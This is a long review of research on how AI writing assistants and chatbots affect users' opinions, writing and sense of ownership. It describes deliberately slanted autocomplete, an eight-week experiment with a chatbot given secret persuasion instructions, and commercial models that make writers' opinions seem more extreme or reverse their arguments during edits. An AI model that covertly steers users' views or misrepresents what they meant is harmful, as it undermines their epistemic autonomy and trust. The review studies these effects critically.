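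Compared with unassisted writers, people whose assistant favored social media were about twice as likely to argue that it is good, and people whose assistant criticized it were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Convenience explains only part of this effect. Writers who finished in under 160 seconds followed the assistant most, but it also affected those who took four to six minutes. Participants also wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant.

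In a survey after the writing task, 45% of writers who had used the favorable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of unassisted writers. The favorable assistant shifted opinion by 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread) and the critical one by 0.19, which are both small effects. A randomly chosen writer from the favorable-assistant group would hold a more favorable opinion than a randomly chosen unassisted writer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the assistant had no effect.

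Jakesch and colleagues asked participants about their prior opinions only at the end of the experiment, because people who state a view before the task may feel bound to it. The assistants appear to have affected these answers too, by 0.14 standard deviations, so some participants may have remembered their old opinion as closer to their new one than it was. The difference is small and could be partly due to chance, but it concerns self-knowledge, which these experiments otherwise hardly examine.

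### Five more issues

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) extended this result with two experiments on a total of 2,582 people. The researchers preregistered both experiments, recording their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterward.

Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes one experiment in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. One group wrote alone. A second received completions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favor testing. A third read a list of the AI's arguments for testing before writing without completions. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to disguise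 its purpose.

In the other experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant ran on GPT-4 and leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. This time the researchers had asked for participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how far each person's opinions had shifted. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

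Participants gave their opinions on a scale from 1 (no) through 3 (not sure) to 5 (yes). In the testing experiment, people who wrote with the slanted assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone. In the four-topic experiment, people who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier positions toward the assistant's, while those who wrote alone did not move. This result fills the main gap in the 2023 experiment, but it comes from an overlapping team, so an independent replication would add more than another study by the same group.

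The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants in the testing experiment who accepted no suggested words. Participants chose whether to accept suggestions, so this comparison is weaker than a randomized one. But Jakesch and colleagues had found that people accept fewer suggestions when they disagree with them. Opponents of testing were therefore probably overrepresented in this group, which would make a shift toward testing harder to detect.

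Few participants noticed the slant. About three quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. In the 2023 experiment, people were less likely to notice the slant if they already agreed with it. Only 10% of those whose opinion matched the slant said the suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose opinion it contradicted.

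People can carefully evaluate a one-sided argument without noticing its slant, so whether the shift bypassed their judgment depends on how it came about.

### How writing something could lead to believing it

Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that completions had a stronger effect than a static list of the same kind of material, so the completions did not change minds only by supplying arguments. They conclude that part of the influence comes from leading people to put the slanted views into their own writing. That is a reasonable interpretation, but completions differ from a list in other ways. They appear just when the writer is looking for something to say, and they keep appearing, whereas a reader can skim a list once and forget it. The comparison therefore shows that the format matters, but not which part of it produces the stronger effect.

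In the 2023 experiment, people's posts leaned toward the assistant's side from the first sentence. This also counts against the explanation that the assistant influenced people only through its arguments. If it had persuaded them point by point, their posts should have moved toward its side as they went along.

Self-perception theory, which Daryl Bem developed in the 1960s and 1970s, is one of several explanations of how writing affects belief that predate language models. According to the theory, people whose attitudes are weak or unclear infer them from their own behavior, much as a stranger would. Someone who has never thought much about fracking sees that she has just written three sentences against it and concludes that she is against it. This inference is usually sensible because people mostly write what they think, but it becomes unreliable when a program wrote some of the sentences.

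People try to reduce cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent thoughts. A supporter of the death penalty who has just submitted an essay against it could feel better by softening her support. The meta-analysis *Vicarious Dissonance* notes that psychologists still disagree about when dissonance occurs, and that some think people must feel personally responsible for what they did. If so, a writer who thinks of the completions as the program's work might feel little dissonance.

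Another explanation, biased scanning, is that writing in favor of one side brings that side's arguments to mind, and the writer then draws on them when she gives her opinion in the survey.

In 1978 the psychologists E. Tory Higgins and William Rholes had students read about a man and then describe him in writing to someone who supposedly liked or disliked him. The students adjusted their descriptions to suit the recipient, and their own impressions and memories of the man later shifted toward what they had written. Students who expected to write a description but never did showed no such change. This finding is called "saying is believing", and it may have more than one cause. A writer who adjusts her essay to fit an assistant's suggestions might also come to believe the adjusted version.

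The list condition separates the effect of writing with completions from that of reading arguments, but neither experiment distinguishes between dissonance, self-perception and biased scanning as explanations. Williams-Ceci told Dolan as much, naming these three as the candidates. The simplest versions of self-perception and dissonance do not easily explain the results for people who accepted no suggestions, because those people had not put the assistant's words in their essays. They may still have borrowed its ideas, or lost their own when a suggestion interrupted them, a process that *Reactive Writers* (2026) examines.

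A better test would check whether the shift is smaller among people who began with firm views, as self-perception predicts. Another would ask writers to list every consideration they can think of. Biased scanning predicts that they would list mostly points for the assistant's side, and that prompting them to think of the other side would shrink the shift.

The explanations also have different consequences for autonomy. In biased scanning, the writer still judges by reasons, but she considers a lopsided sample of them. In self-perception, she treats the program's words as evidence of what she thinks. More arguments about fracking would not correct this mistake, because it is about her own mind.

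### Why warnings did not help

In the four-topic experiment, the researchers told some participants before the writing task that the assistant was biased, and told others immediately after it. Neither message reduced the shift. The researchers had expected the advance warning to work because similar warnings have had some success against misinformation.

The warnings may have failed for several reasons. A general warning does not identify which suggestions are slanted, and each may look like a fair point. If the effect comes from what people write, trusting the assistant less will not remove it. To correct for the influence, people must also know how much it has changed their views, and most participants thought it had not changed them at all. Williams-Ceci proposes trying warnings that appear beside the suggestions as people write.

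Warnings can make a chatbot less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, which was instructed to change their minds. ChatGPT was less persuasive to people who had first read that its training data favored sources from the opposing party. Two differences might explain the contrast with completions. A chatbot argues in its own voice, so people can discount what it says, while a completion appears as part of their own sentence. The ChatGPT warning also named a source that people already distrusted. It would take an experiment with both kinds of warning in both settings to show which difference matters.

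Telling participants about the assistant's bias after they had written comes close to applying Christman's historical test. These participants kept their new opinions, but it seems likely that many thought the message did not apply to them, since most people in these experiments saw no influence on their thinking. Keeping the opinions is therefore weak evidence that they had made them their own. In a fairer test, researchers would show each person her answer from weeks earlier beside her new one, explain what had happened in between, and ask which she wanted to keep.

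### When AI rewrites an opinion

Researchers can only estimate what a person would have written without AI completions, but when AI redrafts or edits a text, they can often compare the result with the original.

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) used ordinary commercial models without instructing them to favor a side. In their main experiment, 1,501 British adults gave opinions on political propositions in three forms: a rating from 0 to 100, a few bullet points, and a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then produced its own paragraph from one of these. The writers could edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then chose between it and the one they had written. This experiment and two follow-ups included 2,939 writers and 11,091 readers. The readers rated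 the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

Readers formed different impressions of the same person when they read a version written with AI. Writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, 7.8 points more confident and 9.6 points more optimistic, and their paragraphs seemed 23 points more informative. They also seemed less angry, better educated, richer and more likely to be native speakers of English. All three models changed impressions in broadly the same ways. The changes were about half as large when a model revised a full paragraph as when it had only a rating or bullet points to work from.

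The writers were happy for AI to make them seem clearer and better informed. Most did not want it to make their politics seem more extreme. Yet they edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, usually lightly, and preferred it to their own 63% of the time. In about half of the cases where they preferred it, they said it reflected their opinion better.

This last answer may mean that the AI expressed what people meant but could not put well, as the right phrase did for the women in Fricker's examples. It may also mean that the writers mistook a fluent, confident paragraph for a faithful one. Röttger and colleagues' comparison of readers' impressions with what writers had reported about themselves favors the second interpretation, because the AI versions gave readers a less accurate picture of the writers. Still, both interpretations may be partly right, since a text can capture someone's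 main argument better and misrepresent how strongly she holds it.

Warnings also failed in a follow-up with 669 writers. Those who had to acknowledge a notice that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme edited no more than other writers and liked the AI text no less. The notice described a general tendency, and a writer might respond differently if told that readers had found her own paragraph more extreme than she is.

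The researchers also tried to fix the problem in the software. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position made no clear difference. They also generated several versions and chose the one that a trained program predicted would least distort the writer's position. This cut the added extremity by more than half, but the share of writers who preferred the AI's paragraph fell from 59% to 49%. The confident tone that people liked apparently came with the extremity they disliked, so companies have little commercial reason to remove either.

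These findings don't show that the writers' own opinions changed, because the experiments measured what readers thought of them. Self-perception theory suggests one way the writers' opinions could change. If a writer rereads a paragraph she approved as her own and it sounds more certain than she was, she may conclude that she is certain. Röttger and colleagues did not test this.

### Essays that stopped taking sides

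Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found a change in the opposite direction. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use a small OpenAI model as they liked. About half of the 55 used it little or not at all. The proportion of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. Heavy users also said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were as satisfied with them as the people who wrote alone.

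The experiment randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how heavily to use it. People with no strong opinion about money and happiness may be both more willing to let a program write the essay and less inclined to take a side. Abdulhai and colleagues infer that the AI-written essays failed to convey what users really thought, but the comparison includes no separate measure of what they thought. It is better evidence about the content of the essays than about whether participants changed their minds.

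AI made opinions seem more extreme in one experiment and blander in the other, probably because the models were given different information. Röttger and colleagues always gave the models the writer's position, which became more forceful in the generated text. Heavy users in the essay experiment could enter the question without saying what they thought, and commercial models tend to produce a balanced survey when given a contested question. If this is right, AI may make people who already have an opinion sound too sure of it, and may leave people who are undecided with an essay that takes no position.

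Abdulhai and colleagues then compared how students and AI models revised the same essays. They used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, collected in 2021 before ChatGPT existed, which the students had revised after expert feedback. Three small commercial models revised the same first drafts, with instructions ranging from general improvement to correcting only the grammar. The researchers compared the drafts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them farther and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were told to correct only grammar.

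In one of their examples, a student argued that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready for them. After a grammar edit by Claude Haiku, the sentence said that the *drawbacks* did not outweigh the *benefits* but still concluded that America was not ready, so the argument no longer made sense. The edit also deleted "perhaps". A single example cannot show how common such errors are, and larger models may follow a grammar-only instruction better.

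*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) reaches a milder conclusion about meaning. When models polished existing texts, the core content survived, and 87% of the rewritten texts scored above 0.95 for similarity to the original, where 1 is the maximum. But the writing became less varied. Differences in complexity between texts fell by 21% to 50%, and programs that guess an author's age, personality or politics from style became less accurate.

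The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Both teams used embeddings, which capture a text's topic and vocabulary well but can miss a reversed comparison. For example, swapping "benefits" and "drawbacks" would hardly lower a similarity score. A rewrite can therefore keep nearly everything a person said and still change the clause they cared about most. Someone who checks only that the edited text covers the same topics will not notice the change.

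### Slanted assistants and ordinary ones

The experiments that found attitude shifts from completions all used assistants that researchers had deliberately slanted. They show that a company or government could shift users' attitudes this way, and that an accidental bias of similar strength would too, but they do not show how Gmail affects its users.

Jakesch and colleagues had difficulty slanting GPT-3 because, without the extra reminder, it tended to continue in whatever direction the writer had already taken. An ordinary assistant may therefore seldom talk people out of their opinions and may more often push them further in the direction they started. That could make a political essay more extreme, and it would give Ruth, whose sentence began "I keep letting people down because", more reasons to blame herself.

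*Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) compared how slanted and neutral assistants affect gender stereotypes in writing. In the experiment, 123 students in Bangladesh wrote a career plan for a fictional graduate. The biographies were identical except for the graduate's name and pronouns. Among students who wrote alone, the share of sentences about achievement and independence was 12 percentage points higher in plans for men than in plans for women. The gap was 24 points among students using a chatbot instructed to follow gender stereotypes, and 3 points among those using a chatbot instructed to consider only experience and skills.

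The slanted chatbot's bias thus carried over into the students' essays, and the neutral one may have reduced the bias they started with. An earlier study of students writing peer reviews in German, by Wambsganss and colleagues in 2023, found no carry-over, but its assistant showed no measurable bias. These results cover what students wrote, not what they believed. The researchers had also told the neutral chatbot to avoid stereotypes, so it was not an off-the-shelf product.

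No experiment has yet combined Röttger and colleagues' unmodified models with Williams-Ceci and colleagues' measurements of opinion before and after writing, so the evidence that everyday completions change people's opinions is still indirect.

### Weeks later, and outside the laboratory

The completion experiments measured opinions within minutes of the writing task, so they don't show how long the shifts last. This matters because a lasting shift threatens autonomy more than a brief one. The best evidence on duration comes from conversations with chatbots. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a persuasive conversation remained a month later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up 2,782 people after five to ten months and still detected an effect, though it had decayed substantially.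 If completions work through self-perception instead of argument, their effects might fade faster or more slowly.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, come closest to testing everyday use. They built a general-purpose chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for their own purposes, with some payment for regular use. For eight weeks, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against some participants' opinions of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Other participants had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end. In an earlier task, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave either a favorable or a balanced view.

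| Experiment | What people did | Attitude shift |
|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Wrote one post with slanted completions | 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues, testing experiment | Wrote one essay with slanted completions | Nearly 0.5 points on a five-point scale |
| Velez and colleagues, social media task | Discussed an assigned topic with a slanted chatbot | 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 three weeks later |
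| Velez and colleagues, open persuasion | Had one persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale |
| Velez and colleagues, hidden persuasion | Used a slanted chatbot for eight weeks | 0.03 standard deviations |

The social media task used the same topic as the 2023 completion experiment and produced a similar shift, more than half of which remained after three weeks. The half-point shift from completions is about as large as the one from an openly persuasive conversation, although the issues and participants differed.

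Eight weeks of hidden persuasion about basic income had almost no effect, mainly because the subject rarely came up. Two in five participants never had a conversation that mentioned it, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to the site. This doesn't fully explain the result, because even if the entire effect came from the other three in five, it would be only about 0.06 standard deviations among them. A passing remark in a conversation about something else evidently persuades much less than a discussion of the topic itself.

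The same limit applies to completions about fracking, since few people write about it, but much less to completions about the writer. Someone who keeps a journal in an app that suggests text may write about her failings, family and plans every night, focusing on them each time.

### Paid participants and personal questions

Most of these participants were online volunteers who earned a small fee. Jakesch and colleagues, for example, paid $1.50 for about six minutes' work. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) points out that such workers have less reason than ordinary users to check that the suggestions they accept express what they mean, so experiments may overestimate the influence on text. The larger effect on hurried writers is consistent with this. Survey answers are less likely to be affected by this problem, because choosing the assistant's side saves no effort.

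People are not always more careful when the stakes are higher. Abdulhai and colleagues examined reviews for a leading machine learning conference that prohibited AI-generated reviews and let senior colleagues see who wrote each one. A detection program classified about a fifth of the reviews as AI-generated. In a sample of papers that had received one review of each kind, the AI reviews commented more on reproducibility and less on clarity. Some experts therefore let AI determine what they said about their colleagues' work, though the reviews do not show whether it also changed their judgment.

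Findings about people's opinions on public issues may not apply to their beliefs about themselves. Ruth knows far more about her own year than most people know about fracking, and she has more reason to care about getting it right, which should make her harder to influence. But self-perception theory predicts the strongest effects when people have only a weak sense of the answer themselves, and late on a bad evening Ruth may have only a vague idea of why she lets people down. So it is unclear from the theory whether a slanted completion would influence her more or less than it influenced people writing about the death penalty.

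An experiment on personal writing could also check people's new beliefs against records such as Ruth's delivery dates, which no experiment on opinions about the death penalty can do.

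## Interviews and keystroke records of people writing with suggestions

Slanted completions shifted opinions even among people who accepted none of the suggested words. The finished essays can't show why, because they don't include the suggestions a writer read and rejected. *Reactive Writers* therefore studied the writing process, using interviews with 19 people who had just written with an assistant and keystroke records from 1,291 writing sessions. The records came from the 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, whose assistant ran on GPT-3. The interviewees used a similar assistant.

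The interviewees, who lived in the United States and Britain, did the same kind of writing task as the 2023 participants, with an assistant randomly set to be favorable to social media or critical of it. Each writer then watched a replay of the session on a video call. The interviewer paused it at moments such as when a suggestion appeared, and asked what the writer had thought of the suggestion and had been planning to write. The researchers revealed the assistant's slant only after the interview.

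### From a pause to a paragraph

Classic psychological models of writing begin with memory. The writer reads the assignment, searches for relevant experiences and knowledge, and turns what she finds into sentences. The interviewees started this way too. One remembered making friends during the pandemic, and another thought of a wife who had lost friends over political arguments. Then they stopped typing to think, and about two seconds later a sentence appeared at the cursor. (Part of that delay was probably the time the model took to respond.)

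The suggested sentence drew writers' attention away from the thought they were forming. They read it and checked whether they agreed, which took less effort than searching their memory for something to say. If they agreed or had no objection, they often accepted it and then adjusted it to sound like themselves. In this process, which the researchers call "reactive writing", writers decide whether they agree with a suggestion instead of working out what they think about the subject.

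One writer, P7, had planned to say that social media helps people with particular interests, such as a hobby or philosophical debate, find each other. As P7 began typing, the assistant suggested more general sentences about connecting people all over the world and about social media being good for society overall. P7 would not have written these but kept them because they "didn't contradict what I was going to say". P7 then deleted "overall", unsure whether the benefits outweigh the harms, and added personal experiences to explain why the accepted text was true. The deletion removed a qualification but kept the claim that social media is good for society. When the interviewer asked about the AI's influence, P7 denied it and pointed out that some suggestions had not made it into the essay.

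P7's real experiences ended up supporting a claim that P7 had not set out to make. The researchers suggest this could help explain the measured shifts in attitude, since people tend to be more convinced by arguments they have elaborated on themselves. They did not test this explanation.

Other writers moved further from their plans. P15 meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong". After liking several suggestions, P1 and P2 began accepting new ones without reading them to the end. P5 disliked the assistant's favorable sentences and wrote rebuttals to them, so the assistant still determined what P5 wrote about. P6, a trained writer, typed fast to avoid pauses in which suggestions could appear.

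The replays tied each recollection to a visible moment, which makes these accounts better evidence than ordinary memories of writing. Still, the writers described their original plans after seeing what they wrote instead, and a plan interrupted after two seconds may have had little content. P16 said that misinformation and hate speech would never have come to mind without the suggestions. This is a guess, and checking it requires essays by people who wrote without suggestions.

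### The topics of suggestions and essays

The keystroke records include 462 people who wrote alone, 423 who had the favorable assistant and 406 who had the critical one. The researchers used language models to sort suggestions and essays into 20 topics. The favorable assistant often suggested text about global connections, news and learning, and the critical one about addiction, bullying and loneliness. Compared with essays written alone, essays written with an assistant favored the topics it often suggested and covered a narrower range of subjects. Because the assignment was random, the assistants must have caused most of this difference.

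The researchers then looked at how the suggestions each person saw on a topic related to what that person wrote about it.

| | All text in the essay | Text the writers typed themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of writing about a topic after seeing at least one suggestion on it | 3.97 times as high | 1.65 times as high |
| Extra words on a topic for each suggestion about it | 4.43 | 1.95 |

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. If a topic would otherwise appear in 10% of essays, multiplying its odds by 3.97 would raise that to about 31%, and multiplying them by 1.65 would raise it to about 15%. The association was weaker for text that people typed themselves, but it did not disappear.

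These figures are harder to interpret than the comparison between the groups. The assistant based its suggestions on what the writer had already typed, so a writer who began by discussing cyberbullying was likely to see more about it and would probably have continued with it anyway. The self-typed text also includes passages like P7's, in which a writer expands on a sentence she has accepted, so it does not isolate the influence of rejected suggestions. An experiment could isolate that influence by randomly varying the topics of suggestions that writers can read but not accept.

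*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) compares what people wrote with and without an AI suggestion. Apart from any copying, people who saw a suggestion wrote answers that were more like it in vocabulary, structure and attitude toward particular aspects of the question. The resemblance was strongest when the AI had given a complete answer and weaker when it had given an outline. Similarity in overall meaning also rose, but not consistently.

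The keystroke records also provide indirect evidence that suggestions take up attention. On average, people with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 249 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds. The researchers calculated that this would have been only 72 seconds if they had paused in their typing the way people writing alone did, and attribute the extra time to evaluating suggestions. That is plausible, but keystrokes show only that a person stopped typing, not whether they were reading the suggestion or thinking about something else.

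### Why a veto is weaker than authorship

The interviewees felt in control of what they wrote. P14 said they would not have accepted anything they disagreed with. P2 noticed that they had moved away from their initially neutral position but "was fine with it", because they could always take the text back. The interface did let them delete or change every word, but the suggestions still affected what they wrote about.

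A writer can judge every suggestion correctly and still produce a one-sided essay. Suppose she would agree with ten points about social media, five favorable and five critical. Writing alone, she might think of three of each. Her assistant proposes only the five critical ones, and she accepts each after checking that she agrees with it. Her essay is one-sided because she judged the suggestions one at a time, while its balance depends on all of them together. Rejecting suggestions would not have restored the favorable points that the assistant left out.

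She could have typed those points herself, so she had more than a veto. But she would first have had to think of them, and suggestions kept arriving in the pauses when she might have. Authorship includes searching for things to say as well as having the power to approve the result. *Reactive Writers* compares the assistant to the news media, which, according to a long-standing theory in communication research, influence what people think *about* more than what they think.

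Checking whether you agree with a suggestion is also a poor way to detect slant. In *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022), people wrote film reviews with an assistant whose suggestions were slanted. Those whose opinion matched the slant did not notice it. One of them thought the suggestions were negative because the system knew the film was bad. Another thought they reflected opinion on the internet, and began a mildly positive review but became more critical halfway through.

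Ruth's notes app creates the same problem. She would agree with "I'm bad at managing my time" if she checked it quickly, but the app showed it to her before she had reached the better explanation that might have led her to reject it.

One reply is that rejecting and rewriting suggestions are also thinking. Much good thought is reactive, as when a scholar works out her position by disagreeing with a book. P5 had to find reasons against the assistant's claims. Even bad suggestions can help. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Wei, Subbiah and colleagues, 2026), a survey about work that people had done with AI, describes a respondent who learned from the AI's attempts what they did not want, and felt more ownership of the result because the AI had "failed so horribly".

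This reply is correct but incomplete. Writers who argue with suggestions are using their own judgment, and some end up clearer about what they think. But they may still spend their effort on topics the assistant suggested, as P5 did. Whether the ability to reject suggestions protects a writer's epistemic autonomy also depends on how carefully she uses it, and in two experiments, people often accepted suggestions they had good reason to reject.

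In Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec's *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students wrote a proposal for a data analysis and received eight AI suggestions for improving it. The researchers had deliberately made four of them flawed. One, for example, cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references. Students who simply accepted or rejected each suggestion took 81% of the sound ones and 65% of the flawed ones. Students who also had to write a reason for each decision took 86% of the sound ones but only 41% of the flawed ones. Having to give reasons therefore made students more discerning, not just more suspicious. But 41% is still high, and many of the reasons for accepting flawed suggestions had little substance, such as "worth adding".

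Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, had 48 people write a cover letter with an assistant that sometimes suggested text with spelling or grammar mistakes. Half watched a video about how to use the assistant, and half watched one that also explained how it worked. The second group found the assistant easier to use but tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions, and their letters contained more errors. Participants' sense of control seemed to depend more on what the interface let them do than on how well they understood the system. The effect of understanding is uncertain because the sample was small and the results of an eight-person pilot had leaned toward the opposite effect on accepting flawed suggestions.

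A careful reader can find and correct a grammar mistake or a false reference. P15's suggestions about fake news contained no such mistake, so even the written reasons that helped Tao's students might not have helped P15. A writer in that position would instead have to consider what else she could have said.

### When assisted work feels like one's own

In this research, ownership means a person's feeling that a text or idea is their own. Wei and colleagues asked people to describe two recent tasks they had done with AI, one whose result felt like theirs and one that didn't. Respondents tended to disown work they had merely approved. One said, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." They felt more ownership when they had led the work, gone back and forth with the AI, or rewritten what it produced. An artisan who had used AI twice to diagnose car problems felt ownership only the time they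 had steered the search.

People's sense of ownership did not depend on being able to do the work alone. For the task that felt like theirs, 42% said they could "definitely" have managed without AI, compared with 63% for the task that did not. A technology executive who used AI to turn their own novels into graphic novels felt the same as if they had hired an artist. The tasks that people did not feel were theirs were often routine emails or formatting, which they could have done themselves but did not care about. The kind of task, rather than how people used AI, may therefore explain some of the difference in ownership.

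One participant, a specialist in clinical informatics, said the task that felt like their own was using AI to decide which jobs to aim for in a career change. The AI had found patterns in their experience and choices that they had missed. The feeling of ownership could have come from recognizing something true about themselves, as the women in Fricker's examples did, or from accepting a flattering pattern as their own.

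The survey is useful for suggesting ideas, but not for estimating how common these experiences are. The researchers recruited through their professional networks, university mailing lists and social media, and most respondents were white, well educated and frequent users of AI. Of the 117 people who began the survey, 64 described at least one task and 52 finished.

Other research also links ownership to how much of the thinking a person did. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), people felt the most ownership when they wrote alone, less when the program slowed them down or restricted their access to the chatbot, and least when they used ordinary ChatGPT. They defined ownership partly by whose ideas and thinking had shaped the answer. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), a study of 176 people doing professional writing, found that AI assistance reduced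 their effort and their sense of ownership, while evaluators rated the texts broadly similar in quality.

Writers' sense of ownership is therefore an unreliable guide to how much the assistant influenced them. Reactive writers put a lot of work into checking, editing and adding examples, so a text can feel like theirs even if the assistant introduced its main idea. People may also feel no ownership of a form letter that says exactly what they meant.

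Most of the writing in these studies was about public issues or work. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, Salavath and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. Its 401 participants wrote about things they were grateful for or wrote a thank-you letter. Half received completions after a pause of about a second. After 20 seconds without typing, the others received questions in a side panel, such as how a friendship had affected a hobby, and had to write the answers themselves.

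People who received questions gave themselves a larger share of ownership than people who received completions did when asked to divide it between themselves and the AI. But they were no more likely to feel in control, and on a separate scale both groups rated the text as equally their own. Among people who received completions, those who accepted a larger proportion tended to claim less ownership. The correlation was -0.43, where -1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 none. This does not show that accepting text weakened ownership, because people who cared less about the exercise may have accepted more.

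Participants' comments resemble those in the *Reactive Writers* interviews. Thirteen percent of participants given completions complained that the suggestions interrupted their train of thought, compared with 6% of those given questions. Twelve percent of those given questions said without being asked that the AI had made them think more deeply, compared with 2% of those given completions. But one person who rarely accepted a completion said the suggestions "spurred my thought process", and participants' positive feelings rose more with completions than with questions.

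The two kinds of help differed in timing, position and content, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. It also had no group that wrote without AI. A language model's ratings of the texts showed no difference in how much people disclosed about themselves. Nobody measured whether the completions changed what people were grateful for, although that would have been the best evidence about self-understanding.

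### Forming one's own ideas first

If suggestions displace a search the writer hasn't finished, letting her finish it first should help. Interviews in *PeerPen* (2026), a study of a tool for writing replies in online mental health support groups, fit this idea. People who drafted a reply and then revised it with AI described the process as a collaboration, while several of those who started from the AI's text felt like proofreaders. One participant was comfortable splitting the work evenly with the AI, as long as their own draft came first.

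In an experiment reported in *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people for ideas to support a health claim, for example that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain conditions. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and half had to write at least three ideas of their own before they could use it. On a seven-point scale, those who came up with their own ideas first rated their ownership at 4.99 on average, compared with 3.97 for the other group. They also felt more autonomous and gave themselves more credit. Their ideas shared less vocabulary with the AI's, with an average similarity score of 0.65, compared with 0.90 for the other group.

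The design partly explains the lower similarity, since these participants wrote three ideas before they saw any of the AI's. The variety of each person's ideas did not differ significantly between the groups. Thinking first therefore led people to keep more of their own ideas, but there is no good evidence that it made their ideas more varied.

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, found that the best time to use a chatbot depends on how long people have for the task. The 393 participants acted as city council members responding to a settlement offer from a company that had polluted the local water. They had to write an essay justifying their decision, using seven documents of varying reliability. They could use a chatbot during the first third of the task, throughout, during the final third, or not at all.

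With only ten minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays, averaging 3.80 with early access and 3.49 with continuous access, compared with 2.75 for people who had no chatbot. With thirty minutes, people who began alone tended to do better than those who had the chatbot from the start. Those who got the chatbot late also wrote less one-sided essays than people who never had it, which supports working out a position first and then using AI to find what is missing.

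A writer who forms her own ideas before seeing a suggestion can compare the two, instead of asking only whether the suggestion seems acceptable. *Reactive Writers* similarly recommends that programs show completions at the cursor only once the writer's direction is clear, and put suggestions that might change her topic or position in a sidebar, with alternatives. The study did not test this arrangement. If designers let users choose the timing instead, users may find it hard to learn from experience when to wait. In the council experiment, people's ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between conditions, although the quality of their essays did.

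## Experiments on cognitive offloading and memory for one's own ideas

Most studies of writing with suggestions followed people for a single session. What people retain a week or a month later depends partly on what they stored in their own memory. Psychologists were studying what people remember when they use notebooks, computers and search engines before chatbots existed.

Suppose Ruth keeps the app's phrase, "I'm bad at managing my time". If she becomes less able to explain her own behavior without help, she has lost a skill. If she later remembers the explanation as one she thought of herself, she has made an error of source memory, the memory of where an idea or text came from. If she starts to see herself as a disorganized person, her self-understanding has changed. Each of these can happen without the others. Most experiments measure skill or source memory, using material that has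 little to do with the participants' own lives.

### When offloading pays

Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert's review *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) gives everyday examples of offloading, such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture or programming a phone with a reminder. They give a metacognitive explanation, in which people offload because of what they believe about their own minds. Someone who doubts that she will remember an appointment sets a reminder. If she misjudges her memory, she will set reminders she doesn't need or skip one she needs.

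People judge fairly well when to offload memory on simple tasks. Hu, Luo and Fleming (2019), in *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading*, had participants learn pairs of words and let them save some of the pairs on a computer. Participants saved the hardest pairs, and their confidence in their own memory predicted whether they consulted what they had saved. According to *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, reminders can cut memory errors tenfold or more in experiments, though setting them takes time and effort.

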